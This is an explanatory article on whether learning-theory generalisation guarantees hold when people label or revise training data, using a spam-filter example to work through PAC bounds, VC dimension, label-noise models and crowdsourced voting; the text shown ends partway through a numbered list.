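# Do learning-theory generalisation guarantees hold when people supply or revise the training data?

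## What does a generalisation guarantee promise, and what must be true for it to hold?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a model fitted to a limited set of examples will also do well on new ones. Its central results are generalisation bounds, which are theorems that limit, with a stated probability, the gap between a model's average error on its training data and its expected error on new data. They assume that examples arrive by a random process that nobody steers. In many working systems, however, people label the training data, choose which examples go in, correct the model as it learns, rewrite the inputs, or rank the outputs. Any such system is called a human-in-the-loop system, and whether the theorems still apply to it depends on what the people do.

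Suppose a company's staff mark a month's incoming messages as spam or not spam, and a program fits a filter to those labels to sort the next month's mail. A theorem can guarantee that, with probability at least 95% over the luck of which messages came in, the filter will misfile at most 5% of future mail. It cannot guarantee that the filter will get any particular message right, or rule out a freak month in which, say, no loan scams arrived. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced guarantees of this form in 1984, in what is now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The 95% is the "probably" and the 5% is the "approximately". Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, gives a typical certificate, a risk of at most 0.12 with probability at least 0.99, and notes that it does not show whether more data would lower the 0.12.

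The 5% is a limit on the filter's risk, or expected error on new data, which here is the chance that it wrongly sorts a message drawn at random from the stream of mail. Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody has the whole stream. The company can compute the empirical risk, which is the share of the training messages that the filter gets wrong, and a generalisation bound links the two. Risk is an average over all mail, so if supplier invoices make up 3% of the mail, a filter with a risk of 5% may still junk every invoice.

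A low empirical risk proves little on its own. *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, begins with a naive spam filter that memorises every message the user has labelled as spam. It makes no errors on the training messages but has no basis for classifying a new one. The usual remedy is to restrict the program in advance to a set of filters, called the hypothesis class. Some such restriction is unavoidable. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, for any learning method that sees fewer than half as many examples as there are possible inputs, there is some source of data on which it has at least a one-in-seven chance of an error of 12.5% or more, even though a perfect rule for that source exists.

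### From one filter to a million

Suppose that before the month begins, the staff write down twenty suspicious words. Each subset of these words defines a filter that flags every message containing at least one word in the subset. There are M = 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible filters. Let n be the number of training messages, ε the error the company will tolerate, and δ the probability of failure it will accept.

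Take the easy case first, in which some filter on the list sorts all mail correctly. The program returns any filter that makes no mistakes on the n training messages. Call a filter bad if its risk is above ε. A bad filter sorts one random message correctly with probability below 1 − ε. The messages are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the bad filter survives all n messages with probability at most (1 − ε)^n, which is itself at most e^(−εn). There are at most M bad filters. The chance that at least one of them survives is no larger than the sum of their separate chances (this step is the union bound), so it is at most M·e^(−εn). Requiring that to be no more than δ gives

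n ≥ (ln M + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With 2^20 filters and both ε and δ at 0.05, the right-hand side is (13.86 + 3.00)/0.05, or 338 messages after rounding up. As a check, a bad filter survives 338 messages with probability at most 0.95^338, about 3 in 100 million, so the probability that any of the million or so filters is bad and survives is at most about 3%. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of filters, so adding a twenty-first word would double the number of filters but require only 14 more messages.

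Twenty words will not really separate spam from everything else, so in practice every filter on the list makes some mistakes. The program then picks the filter with the lowest empirical risk, a rule called empirical risk minimisation. For one filter fixed beforehand, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent bounded quantities, shows that the empirical risk and the risk differ by more than ε with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). But the program chose its filter by looking at the data, and Alquier points out that the inequality does not cover such a choice.

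Filters that sort mail by tossing a coin show the problem. Each has a 1 in 2^20 chance of sorting twenty messages correctly. If the program has 2^20 of these filters to choose from, more likely than not at least one will sort all twenty correctly. That filter will still be wrong on about half of next month's mail.

The union bound repairs this too. It adds up the failure chances of all M filters, so that with high probability every filter on the list has an empirical risk close to its risk, including whichever one the program ends up choosing. Theorists call this uniform convergence. The requirement becomes

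n ≥ ln(2M/δ) / (2ε²),

which for the same numbers is 3,511 messages, about ten times as many as before. The difference comes from the square on ε. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe the same two regimes: the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the training error is zero, and in proportion to 1/√n when it is not.

These 3,511 messages hold the gap to 0.05, which is not quite what the company wants. It would like a filter nearly as good as the best one on the list. Excess risk, in this section, means how much worse the chosen filter is than that best one, and it can reach twice the gap, since the chosen filter may look 0.05 better than it is while the best one looks 0.05 worse. Holding the excess risk itself to 0.05 takes 14,042 messages by this argument. (Some authors also use "excess risk" for the gap, as Hardt and Recht mention, so it pays to check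 which one a given theorem limits.)

### Classes too large to count

Many hypothesis classes are infinite, which makes ln M infinite and the bound above useless. Suppose another program gives each message a suspicion score, and a filter flags every message that scores above some cut-off. Any real number can be the cut-off, so this class is infinite. Yet it is much simpler than the twenty-word class and should need less data.

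The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures that crudeness. A class of models shatters a set of points if every possible labelling of those points is produced by some model in the class. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Cut-offs shatter any single score, because a cut-off below the score flags the message and a cut-off above it lets the message through. They cannot shatter two different scores, because no cut-off flags the lower score and passes the higher one. The VC dimension is therefore 1, even though there are infinitely many cut-offs. If filters may flag an interval of scores, the dimension is 2. For the twenty-word filters it is 20, because if twenty messages each contain exactly one listed word, different in each message, some subset of the words will produce any given labelling. The dimension often equals the number of adjustable parameters,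 but a class of sine-wave classifiers with one adjustable frequency has infinite VC dimension.

The VC dimension can be used in the bound because it limits how many ways a class can label n points. On n different scores, the cut-offs can produce only n + 1 of the 2^n conceivable labellings. Sauer's lemma generalises this to any class of VC dimension d, which produces at most on the order of n^d labellings of n points. The proof of the VC bound can therefore count labellings where the earlier proof counted models, which replaces ln M with roughly d·ln n. In the form that Hardt and Recht give, the gap is at most √((d·ln n + ln(1/δ))/n) for every model in the class at once, with probability 1 − δ.

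Under the fundamental theorem of statistical learning, a class of yes-or-no classifiers is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) traces the theorem to the uniform convergence results that Vapnik and Chervonenkis had by 1971 and Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, which Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Warmuth and Haussler brought together in 1989. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) interprets the theorem as a relation between VC dimension, sample size, accuracy and confidence. A lower dimension allows a smaller sample, greater accuracy or higher confidence. However, if the learning must also be private, so that no single person's record has much influence on the result, a finite VC dimension no longer guarantees that the class is learnable.

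VC dimension is a worst-case measure, so unlike Rademacher complexity, it does not depend on how easy or hard the incoming mail is to sort. To calculate Rademacher complexity, we discard the labels of the training messages and assign each message +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. We then find the model in the class whose answers, also written as +1 and −1, agree best with the tosses, measuring agreement by multiplying each answer by its toss and averaging over the sample. The Rademacher complexity is the expected value of that best average over all tosses. A class with a single model scores zero, since a fixed set of answers matches half the tosses on average. A class that can produce every labelling of the sample scores one, the maximum. To get a bound, theorists do the same calculation with the models' losses instead of their answers, and the gap is then at most twice the result plus a term of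 order 1/√n. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) notes that Rademacher complexity depends on the distribution of the data, unlike PAC learnability in the older theory.

Algorithmic stability is a property of the learning procedure rather than the class. It measures how much the loss on a fresh message changes when that message replaces one in the training set and the filter is retrained. Hardt and Recht prove that the average change, taken over all positions in the sample, equals the expected generalisation gap exactly, so a procedure that hardly reacts to any single example cannot overfit much. For some procedures one can calculate the worst case. If the loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters (it curves upwards like a bowl, with curvature at least μ) and changes at a rate of at most L, then swapping one example changes the loss on any message by at most 4L²/(μn),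 whatever the size of the class. Hardt and Recht's theorem does not cover a person correcting a label because the filter got it wrong. Such a correction also changes one training example, but the proof requires the old and new examples to be statistically interchangeable, and a label corrected for that reason is not a random draw.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the union bound in another way. Before seeing any data, someone chooses a prior, which spreads a total weight of one over the models in the class. Training produces a second set of weights, the posterior, and the learner sorts each message with a model drawn according to it. Alquier explains that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior, replaces the ln M of the finite bound. In one common version, the average risk under the posterior exceeds the average empirical risk by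 at most √((KL + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1))). If the prior puts equal weight on each of the 2^20 word filters and training settles on one of them, the divergence is ln M, or 13.86. With 3,511 messages the gap is then at most 0.060, slightly worse than the 0.05 of the direct argument. If the prior had given that filter a weight of 1% because an experienced colleague thought it promising, the limit would be 0.047. A good guess tightens the bound only if people made it before they saw the data.

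For large neural networks, many of these formulas give vacuous bounds, which are true but uninformative, such as "the error is at most 130%". This problem comes from the size of the networks and would exist even if people neither supplied nor revised the data.

### What people can and cannot change

Theorists often describe PAC guarantees as distribution-free, meaning that they hold for any distribution of the mail. They still require every example, in training and in use, to be drawn independently from the same distribution.

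The VC dimension depends only on the hypothesis class. If the staff mislabel a third of the mail, or label only the messages that look difficult, the cut-off filters still have VC dimension 1, and the VC bound has the same value as before. People who change the data don't change the VC dimension as long as the class stays fixed, but they do affect whether the theorem that uses it applies. The Rademacher complexity can change with the data because it is computed from the sample, but its theorem also requires an independent sample from the right distribution.

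Five conditions have to hold, and the short proof for the word filters is enough to show where each one does its work.

1. Independence. The survival probability (1 − ε)^n is a product of n factors, and probabilities multiply like this only for independent events. Suppose the 338 messages are really 26 copies each of 13 mailings. The exponent drops from 338 to 13, and a single bad filter now survives about half the time.

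2. The same distribution in training and use. Each factor is 1 − ε because the chance of sorting a training message correctly is one minus the risk. That holds only if the risk refers to the same stream of mail that supplied the training messages. A filter trained on the sales department's mail has some risk on sales mail, and the theorem is silent about the legal department.

3. Correct labels. What the program checks is agreement with the recorded label, which is whatever the member of staff wrote down. What the company cares about is the true label, the one by which it will in the end judge the filter. In the easy case the proof also needs the perfect filter to survive training, and one wrong label can eliminate it. The Hoeffding version does go through with wrong labels, but its conclusion is then about agreement with the staff.

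4. Choices fixed in advance. The union bound adds up M terms, so somebody must have drawn up the list of M filters without looking at the sample. If the staff read the training mail first and then pick their twenty words from a vocabulary of 10,000, the list that counts is every filter they might have ended up with, meaning every set of up to twenty words from the 10,000. The requirement rises from 338 messages to about 2,900. That is affordable, and it shows that looking at the data is not fatal when one can count the options. The trouble is that people revising a system seldom know what they would have done had the data come out differently.

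5. A population that does not respond to the model. The risk of a filter is an average over a fixed stream of mail, and the filter has no influence on that stream anywhere in the definition. Spammers read their own bounce rates. Once the filter is running they change their wording, and the mail it then meets comes from a distribution that the filter helped to create. The second condition also fails when this happens, but ordinary drift (a new product line, a change of season) would carry on in the same way whichever filter the company had picked. With a responsive population each filter brings about its own future mail, so a ranking of filters on last month's mail may not survive their release.

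Some of these conditions are easier for a company to check than others. It can look for duplicates, compare this month's mail with last month's, and have a second person relabel a few hundred messages. The fourth condition is harder to check because it concerns the history of decisions behind the filter, which the data file does not record.

People can break these conditions in different ways, depending on their role. Labelling puts the third condition at risk, because each mistake or difference of opinion makes the recorded label differ from the true one. Choosing which examples to label makes the training sample differ from the mail in use, and if each choice depends on earlier answers, the examples are no longer independent either. When staff correct a filter while it is still learning, its current mistakes determine which example comes next, so the examples are neither independent nor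 fixed in advance. Rewriting inputs shifts the distribution, and if senders rewrite them to get past the filter, the population changes in response to the model. Ranking, the usual way to train language models on human preferences, replaces the true label with a judgement about which of two outputs is better, and the trained model may produce outputs unlike any that people compared.

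## What does the guarantee cover when the labels are wrong?

Wrong labels do not by themselves invalidate a generalisation bound. When the staff mislabel some of the month's mail, the bound still limits how often the filter's decisions will differ from their labels, but not how often it will be wrong. If the staff mark every supplier invoice as spam, a filter that junks every invoice can have zero empirical risk and a valid bound.

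Even this limited guarantee requires the messages and their recorded labels to be independent draws from one fixed distribution. A labeller who gets careless on Friday afternoons makes errors in runs, so the draws are no longer independent. *The Exploration of Error Bounds in Classification with Noisy Labels* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the excess risk of deep networks trained on noisy labels when nearby examples depend on each other, provided the dependence weakens as examples get further apart in the sequence. The proof compares the sequence with one made of independent blocks.

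Whether low disagreement with the staff also means few true errors depends on which messages the staff get wrong.

### Random mistakes

In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied the mildest case, where each label flips independently with the same probability q, below one half, regardless of the example. They illustrate it with a customs official who learns to spot smugglers from luggage searches. A search sometimes misses contraband or incriminates a traveller after someone else hid contraband in their bag.

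A filter can then disagree with a recorded label in two ways. The filter may be wrong and the label right, which has probability (true error) × (1 − q), or the filter may be right and the label wrong, which has probability (1 − true error) × q. Adding the two gives

recorded error = q + (1 − 2q) × true error.

If the staff mislabel a fifth of the mail at random, a filter with a true error of 5% will disagree with them on 23% of it, and a perfect filter will disagree on 20%. Because 1 − 2q is positive, a filter with a lower recorded error also has a lower true error. Anyone who knows q can solve the formula for the true error and turn a bound on disagreement with the staff into a bound on real mistakes.

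The noise does cost data. A difference of 0.05 in true error shrinks to 0.03 in recorded error when q is 0.2, and to 0.01 when q is 0.4. The number of examples needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so Angluin and Laird's requirement is

n ≥ 2 ln(2M/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2q)²).

At q = 0.4, the factor 1/(1 − 2q)² is 25. For the roughly one million word filters, with ε and δ at 0.05 and a perfect filter on the list, the number of messages required rises from 14,042 to about 351,000.

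A more careful analysis, which compares a bad filter with the perfect one, needs far fewer messages. The two filters sort most messages the same way, and a wrong label on one of those counts equally against both. Only the messages they sort differently matter. These make up at least a share ε of the mail, and the recorded label on each agrees with the perfect filter with probability 1 − q. A standard Chernoff bound then shows that the bad filter does as well as the perfect one on n messages with probability at most (1 − ε(1 − 2√(q(1 − q))))^n. When q = 0, this is the (1 − ε)^n of the noise-free proof.

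| Flip rate q | Recorded error of a filter with 5% true error | Messages by Angluin and Laird's formula | Messages when only disputed ones count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 14,042 | 338 |
| 0.2 | 23% | 39,005 | 1,686 |
| 0.4 | 41% | 351,037 | 16,689 |

Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had already found a better bound, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends this bound to infinite classes. For VC dimension d, on the order of d/(ε(1 − 2q)²) examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, and no method can succeed with far fewer.

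The company doesn't need to know q in advance. A perfect filter disagrees with the staff at a rate of exactly q and every other filter disagrees more, so the lowest disagreement rate on the list is an estimate of q. Angluin and Laird's procedure starts from the guess that q is below 1/4, tests the guess on a batch of examples, and moves on to 3/8, 7/16 and so on if it fails. Estimating q this way requires a perfect filter on the list. If the best of the word filters has a true error of 0.05 and the staff err on 20% of messages, the lowest disagreement rate is 0.23. A perfect filter would have the same rate if the staff erred on 23% of messages, so the company can't tell the two situations apart from the rate alone.

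Finding the filter with the fewest disagreements may also take too long. Angluin and Laird proved that the search is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast in every case, even for rules that simply require every condition on a list to be met. A word filter is such a rule, since it passes a message exactly when every word in its subset is absent. A computer can try all the subsets of 20 words but not all the subsets of 2,000. Angluin and Laird's procedure avoids this search. Applied to mail, it judges the words one at a time. If "jackpot" belongs in the correct filter, every message containing it is truly spam, and the staff will have recorded about a share q of those messages as legitimate. If the word also appears in a fair amount of legitimate mail, that share will be higher. The procedure keeps the reasonably common words whose share is close to q. It may miss the filter with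 the fewest disagreements, but with high probability the one it builds has a true error below ε.

### Mistakes that an opponent chooses

Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* drops the assumption that errors are random. In their model, each training example comes with probability q from an adversary, who can supply any message with any label and who knows the correct rule, the distribution of the mail and the current state of the learning program. A "not spam" button that spammers can press on their own messages comes fairly close to this model.

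They proved that, for practically any class of rules, no learner can guarantee a true error below ε unless

q < ε / (1 + ε).

For a learner to reach a true error of 5%, the adversary must control less than 4.8% of the examples. The proof constructs two possible correct labellings that produce identical data. In a simplified version for mail, invoices make up a share ε of the genuine stream, the adversary controls a share q of the examples, and the learner must find out whether invoices are spam. If they are, genuine invoices labelled as spam make up (1 − q)ε of the examples, and the adversary uses its whole share q for invoices labelled as legitimate. If invoices are legitimate, both sets of labels are reversed. When q = (1 − q)ε, or equivalently q = ε/(1 + ε), the learner sees the same mixture either way and can only guess.

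More data would not help, because the two mixtures are the same at any sample size. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that even below the limit, the number of examples needed rises steeply as the noise rate approaches it. If the noise rate is Δ below the limit, any learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Kearns and Li showed that picking the rule with the fewest disagreements succeeds when q is below ε/4, or 1.25% for a true error of 5%.

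Adversarial noise is much harder to learn from than random noise. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms can reach any desired accuracy when labels are flipped at random at any rate bounded away from one half, whereas in several adversarial models the error essentially cannot fall below the noise rate. An adversary does more damage because it can concentrate its errors. Random flips at a rate of 4.8% spoil 4.8% of the invoice labels, but an adversary who puts the same number of errors on invoices alone spoils half of the invoice labels.

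To do that, it must be able to choose the messages. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026), a survey chapter, shows that malicious noise confined to the labels is no harder than random noise for a learner who minimises disagreements. The disputed-message count makes this plausible. If chance decides which labels the adversary may touch, it can do no worse than flip all of those labels, and on each disputed message the recorded label still agrees with the perfect filter with probability at least 1 − q.

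### Mistakes that depend on the message

Most staff mislabel messages because the messages are difficult, not at random or deliberately, so the chance of a wrong label varies from message to message. The theory distinguishes cases where the correct label is still the more likely one for every message from cases where it isn't.

When the flip rate, the probability that a message's recorded label is wrong, is below one half for every message, a learner with enough data can recover the correct rule. The easiest case is Massart noise, where the flip rate stays below one half by at least a fixed margin. Tsybakov noise is more realistic. It lets the flip rate come arbitrarily close to one half, as it might for a newsletter that even an expert would hesitate over, provided such messages are rare. The share of messages whose flip rate is within t of one half must be at most a constant times t^(α/(1−α)),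 where α lies between 0 and 1 and a higher α means fewer borderline messages.

In 2006 Massart and Nédélec bounded the excess risk of empirical risk minimisation under Tsybakov noise and also proved a lower limit for all methods. The two results differed by a logarithmic factor, and for twenty years nobody knew which was right. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise*, closed the question in August 2026 with an algorithm that matches the lower limit. With probability 1 − δ its excess risk, measured against the best rule in the class, is at most a constant times

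((d + ln(1/δ)) / n)^(1/(2−α)).

The algorithm splits the inputs into regions of roughly similar noise and picks a rule from the class that meets a separate error limit in each region. Halving the excess risk takes about twice the data when α is near 1 and four times the data when α is near 0. These are the 1/n and 1/√n rates of ordinary learning theory, and Tsybakov noise with α between 0 and 1 gives rates between them.

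This excess risk is measured against the recorded labels. When a filter sorts borderline newsletters wrongly, it adds almost nothing to the excess risk, because the staff are nearly evenly split on them, but each mistake is a true error. Under the same noise condition, the true error is at most a constant times the excess risk raised to the power α. With α = 1/2, the bound on excess risk falls as n^(−2/3) but the bound on true error falls only as n^(−1/3), so halving the bound on true error takes eight times the data.

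The guarantee fails if the staff are more often wrong than right about some kind of message. Angluin and Laird give a small example with two kinds of input, both of which belong to the category. One kind makes up 10% of the data, and its labels are wrong 60% of the time. The other makes up 90%, and its labels are wrong 48% of the time. The correct rule disagrees with the recorded labels 49.2% of the time, while a rule that excludes the rarer kind disagrees only 47.2% of the time. With enough data, the learner will therefore choose the second rule, even though fewer than half of the labels are wrong overall.

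### How much a label reveals

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures the problem separately for each input. At a given input, each class has a probability of being the true label and a probability of being the recorded label. For each class, the paper calculates how far its probability falls below that of the most likely class, once using the recorded-label probabilities and once using the true-label probabilities. It then divides the recorded-label gap by the true-label gap, counting 0/0 as infinite. The smallest of these ratios is the relative signal strength at that input.

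In their three-class example, the second class is certainly correct, so the true probabilities are (0, 1, 0). The annotators are less sure, and the recorded probabilities are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). The second class leads the first by 0.3 in the recorded probabilities and by 1 in the true ones, a ratio of 0.3. Against the third class, the ratio is 0.5. The relative signal strength is the smaller ratio, 0.3. It is zero whenever the most common recorded label is wrong, as it would be if the annotators always recorded the third class. For two classes with random flips, the relative signal strength is 1 − 2q at every input where the true probabilities of the two classes differ, the same factor as in Angluin and Laird's formula.

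Now fix some level κ and let r be the share of inputs where the signal strength is κ or less. Excess risk here is the true error in excess of the best possible predictor's, whether or not that predictor is in the hypothesis class. Zhu and colleagues prove that for K classes, every method that learns only from recorded labels has a worst-case expected excess risk of at least

((K − 1)/K) × r + a term of order (1/κ)√(1/n).

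Empirical risk minimisation that treats every label as correct has an expected excess risk of at most

r + a term of order (1/κ)√(V/n),

up to logarithmic factors, where V is the Natarajan dimension, a version of the VC dimension for more than two classes. The upper bound assumes that the hypothesis class contains the best predictor of the recorded labels.

With two classes and r = 10%, the worst-case floor is 5% excess error, however many labels the company buys. Suppose invoices are 10% of the mail and the staff mark all of them as spam. The training data look the same whether the invoices are truly spam or legitimate. A learner who knew that the invoice labels were worthless could do no better than toss a coin for each invoice, and would get half of them wrong, or 5% of all mail. A learner who trusts the labels will, in the worse case, get all of them wrong, or 10% of all mail. The gap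 between these two error rates is the whole difference between the two r terms.

Some of the inputs counted in r may have a weak signal rather than none, and more data will eventually correct the errors on those. Zhu and colleagues therefore give a second upper bound whose permanent part is only the share of inputs with no signal. The part that depends on n then shrinks more slowly. If the share of weak-signal inputs grows in proportion to κ, that part falls as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many labels.

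Ignoring the noise is nearly the best policy. Wherever the signal strength exceeds κ, a decision's excess error against the true label is at most 1/κ times its excess error against the recorded one, so a learner who predicts the recorded labels well there must also predict the true ones well. Everywhere else the loss is at most r. Minimising disagreement with the recorded labels therefore controls the only part of the error that data can reduce, and the lower bound shows that no method can do much better. This is a worst-case result for a learner with no other information, and someone who knows how the staff make mistakes can do better.

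In this theory, where the wrong labels fall matters more than how many there are. When the true label is certain given the input, recorded labels lead to the right rule exactly when the true class remains the single most likely label for every input. With ten classes, this can hold even if nearly 90% of the labels are wrong, as long as the errors are spread evenly over the other nine. Zhu and colleagues simulated evenly spread errors, and accuracy stayed close to the optimum until the noise reached 50% with two classes and 90% with ten, where it collapsed. If the true label is itself uncertain, uneven errors can make the wrong class the most likely label when the classes' probabilities are close. Zhu and colleagues prove that only perfectly even errors are safe for every possible distribution, but people's errors are seldom that even.

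They also tested the policy on real labelling mistakes, using CIFAR-N, a set of small photographs labelled by human annotators. They extracted image features with DINOv2, a model trained without labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the human labels as if all were correct. On four of the five ten-class label sets, the classifier reached between 98.65% and 98.80% accuracy, compared with 97.39% to 97.65% for ProMix, a leading method designed for noisy labels. With a hundred classes, the classifier reached 83.17% and ProMix 73.79%. On the noisiest ten-class set, where 40.21% of the labels were wrong, ProMix was slightly more accurate, with 96.34% compared with 95.71% for the classifier.

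A linear classifier trained on labels of which two in five were wrong misclassified about one image in 23, which is good evidence that the true class was still the most likely label for most images. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the signal was absent on at most about 4% of the images. That estimate is rough because it comes from comparing two fitted classifiers, one trained on clean labels and one on noisy ones. The comparison with ProMix also depends heavily on DINOv2, since the accuracy of this approach depends on the quality of the features. The policy needs a simple model, because a full ResNet-50 network trained from start to finish on the same kind of data had enough capacity to fit the wrong labels and got worse as the noise increased.

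### Paying for some correct labels

The floor applies to learners who see only the recorded labels, so a company can get below it by paying an expert for some correct ones. Their simplest use is to check the finished filter. If the expert labels a random 500 messages that played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality puts the filter's true error within 0.061 of its error on those 500, with probability 95%, no matter how badly the staff labelled the rest. Getting within 0.02 takes 4,612 messages. (This is for one check of one filter. Revising the filter in response to the result is another matter.)

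Correct labels can also repair the training data. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, study a large set of n noisy examples and a much smaller audited set of n₀ examples that have both the recorded and the correct label. In their main case, chest X-rays, software extracts thousands of labels from health records, but radiologists can verify only a few. How much the audit helps depends on whether the rate of flipped labels varies within a class.

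Suppose first that the staff miss 30% of spam and wrongly flag 10% of legitimate mail, regardless of what the message contains. A message with an even chance of being spam then has a 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 40% chance of being labelled spam. The filter should therefore flag a message when its probability of being labelled spam exceeds 0.4. A filter that ignores the labelling errors and uses 0.5 will pass messages between the two cut-offs, even though they are more likely than not to be spam. The audit needs to estimate only the two error rates. If 200 of 500 audited messages are spam, the resulting cut-off has a standard error of about 0.02. The typical error in each rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n₀, so auditing four times as many messages halves it.

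If the flip rate also depends on the input, as when blurry X-rays are mislabelled more often than sharp ones, the audit must be used to estimate how the rate varies over all possible inputs, and the guarantee becomes much weaker. For neural-network estimates, Zhu, Zhang and Ren prove a bound on the squared error that shrinks more slowly than n₀^(−1/(d + 1)), where d is now the number of input features. Halving the error bound means quartering the bound on squared error, which with ten features would take more than 4^11, or about four million, times as many audited examples. This is an upper bound for the worst input, and actual estimates may well improve faster.

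Once the flip rates are known, the method relabels every example whose recorded probability differs from the cut-off by more than a safety margin. If an expert labels the remaining borderline examples, the bound on excess risk shrinks at the same rate as it would with n correct labels from the start, and the share of examples that need an expert tends to zero as both datasets grow. Without an expert, the method can give each borderline example a random label, drawn afresh in every round of training according to its estimated probability. This adds an error term that depends on how accurately the audit estimated the flip rates, and with a small audit that term can dominate the bound.

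The repair works only where the recorded labels carry some information about the true ones. For every input, the chance of missing a true positive and the chance of flagging a true negative must add up to less than one. Invoices that the staff always mark as spam violate this condition, because the two chances are zero and one, which add up to exactly one. Adjusting the cut-off cannot correct those labels, so the company has to replace them. An audit of 500 random messages would include about 50 invoices, enough to reveal the mistake if somebody looks at invoices separately.

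## What changes when many people label and disagree?

Expert audits are expensive, so companies more often pay several non-experts to label the same data and combine their answers. Different people's mistakes can then cancel out. But labels from one person tend to resemble each other, so a large dataset may hold less information than the same number of independent labels would. And on some questions people disagree because there is no single right answer, which makes it unclear what an error bound refers to.

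### Voting

Suppose each staff member mislabels a fifth of the mail, at random and independently of the others. A majority vote of three people is wrong on 10.4% of messages, and a vote of five on 5.8%. Heinecke and Reyzin (2019), in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise*, prove that a majority vote of k people is wrong with probability at most 2e^(−k(1 − 2q)²/2), where q is their average error rate.

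Majority voting increases labelling errors when most labellers share a mistake. If 60% of the staff believe that legitimate invoices are spam, a majority vote of five mislabels an invoice 68% of the time, and a vote of 51 does so about 93% of the time.

Even when errors are independent, voting until every label is right wastes labels. Learning a word filter to within 5% took 338 correctly labelled messages. To have a 95% chance that all 338 labels are correct, the company needs 29 votes on each message, or 9,802 labels. With one label per message, 1,686 labels were enough at the same error rate. The number of votes needed per message also grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, because more labels could be wrong. Voting is still attractive because clean labels often let the program skip the slow search for the filter with the fewest disagreements.

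A simple majority vote gives a careless worker's labels as much weight as a careful worker's. The Dawid–Skene model (1979) estimates each worker's error rates and the true labels together. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning from Noisy Singly-Labeled Data*, describe the usual procedure, expectation maximisation. It takes the majority votes as provisional true labels and counts how often each worker departs from them. It then uses those error rates to recompute the probability of each true label, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

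Suppose half of the mail is spam, Anna mislabels 5% of messages, and two colleagues mislabel 40% each. Anna marks a message as spam and both colleagues mark it as legitimate. If the message is spam, these labels have probability 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it is legitimate, they have probability 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The probability that the message is spam is therefore 89%, although the majority marked it as legitimate.

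The Dawid–Skene model assumes that workers err independently and that their error rates depend only on the true class, so all messages of the same class are equally hard to label. With ten classes, it has 90 free parameters per worker, and *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) notes that the full model often overfits small datasets. Simpler versions use one parameter per class or one per worker. When the assumptions are false, majority voting can be better. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) gives an example in which majority voting's error falls exponentially but Dawid–Skene's falls only polynomially.

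### One label per message or several

Companies typically buy three to five labels per item. With only one, Dawid–Skene fails because each provisional true label is the worker's own answer, so every worker appears to make no errors. Khetan and colleagues avoid this by training a classifier on the raw labels and using its predictions as the provisional truth. A worker who labels at random will disagree with the classifier more often than a careful worker, as long as the classifier hasn't memorised the labels. The method estimates each worker's error rates from these disagreements, reweights the labels and trains the classifier again.

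For two equally common classes, they bound the excess risk over the best classifier in the class by a constant times

(√r / (1 − 2β)) × (√(V/N) + √(ln(1/δ)/N)),

where N is the total number of labels, r the number per item and V the VC dimension. The quantity β measures the doubt that remains about an item's true label after r people have labelled it. More labels per item reduce β, but they also raise √r because the same budget covers fewer items. If all workers are 90% accurate, the first factor is about 1.56 with one label per item and 1.93 with three. At 70% accuracy the factors are 6.25 and 4.67, so three labels give the better bound. According to Khetan and colleagues, one label is the best choice whenever accuracy is at least 82.5%.

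That threshold comes from comparing upper bounds, and single labels are probably better even well below it. For the word filters, the disputed-message count from the noisy-label proof gives 4,039 labels at 70% accuracy if each message is labelled once, and 5,718 if three people vote on each message. Khetan and colleagues' experiments also favoured single labels at much lower accuracy than the theorem requires. One experiment used the original crowd annotations of MS-COCO, a set of photographs in which workers had marked which of 80 kinds of object appeared. With a fixed budget of 35,000 annotations, labelling each image once worked best. These comparisons assume that unlabelled items are free, but a company with only 1,000 messages has no more to label.

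With all nine annotations per MS-COCO image, the choice of method made little difference. The F1 score, which penalises both missed and spurious objects, was 0.433 for majority voting, 0.447 for Dawid–Skene and 0.451 for the new method, compared with 0.512 for a model trained on the final, cleaned labels.

The theorem's conditions also require many labels from each worker, about 45,000 for 50 workers and δ = 0.05. This looks very pessimistic, since in a simulation with 100 workers and 50,000 images, about 500 labels per worker were enough for the method to perform nearly as well as if it had known the true error rates.

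### When some workers are perfect and others are arbitrary

Awasthi, Blum and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd*, make no assumption about how bad workers err. In their basic setting a clear majority of the crowd, say 70%, always labels correctly, and the other 30% may answer in any way at all. Voting on every message would work, at a cost per message that grows with the dataset. They keep the average cost constant by learning and labelling at the same time:

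1. Train a rough filter on a small set of messages that many people have voted on. For a final error of ε = 5%, its error may be √ε/2, or 11.2%.
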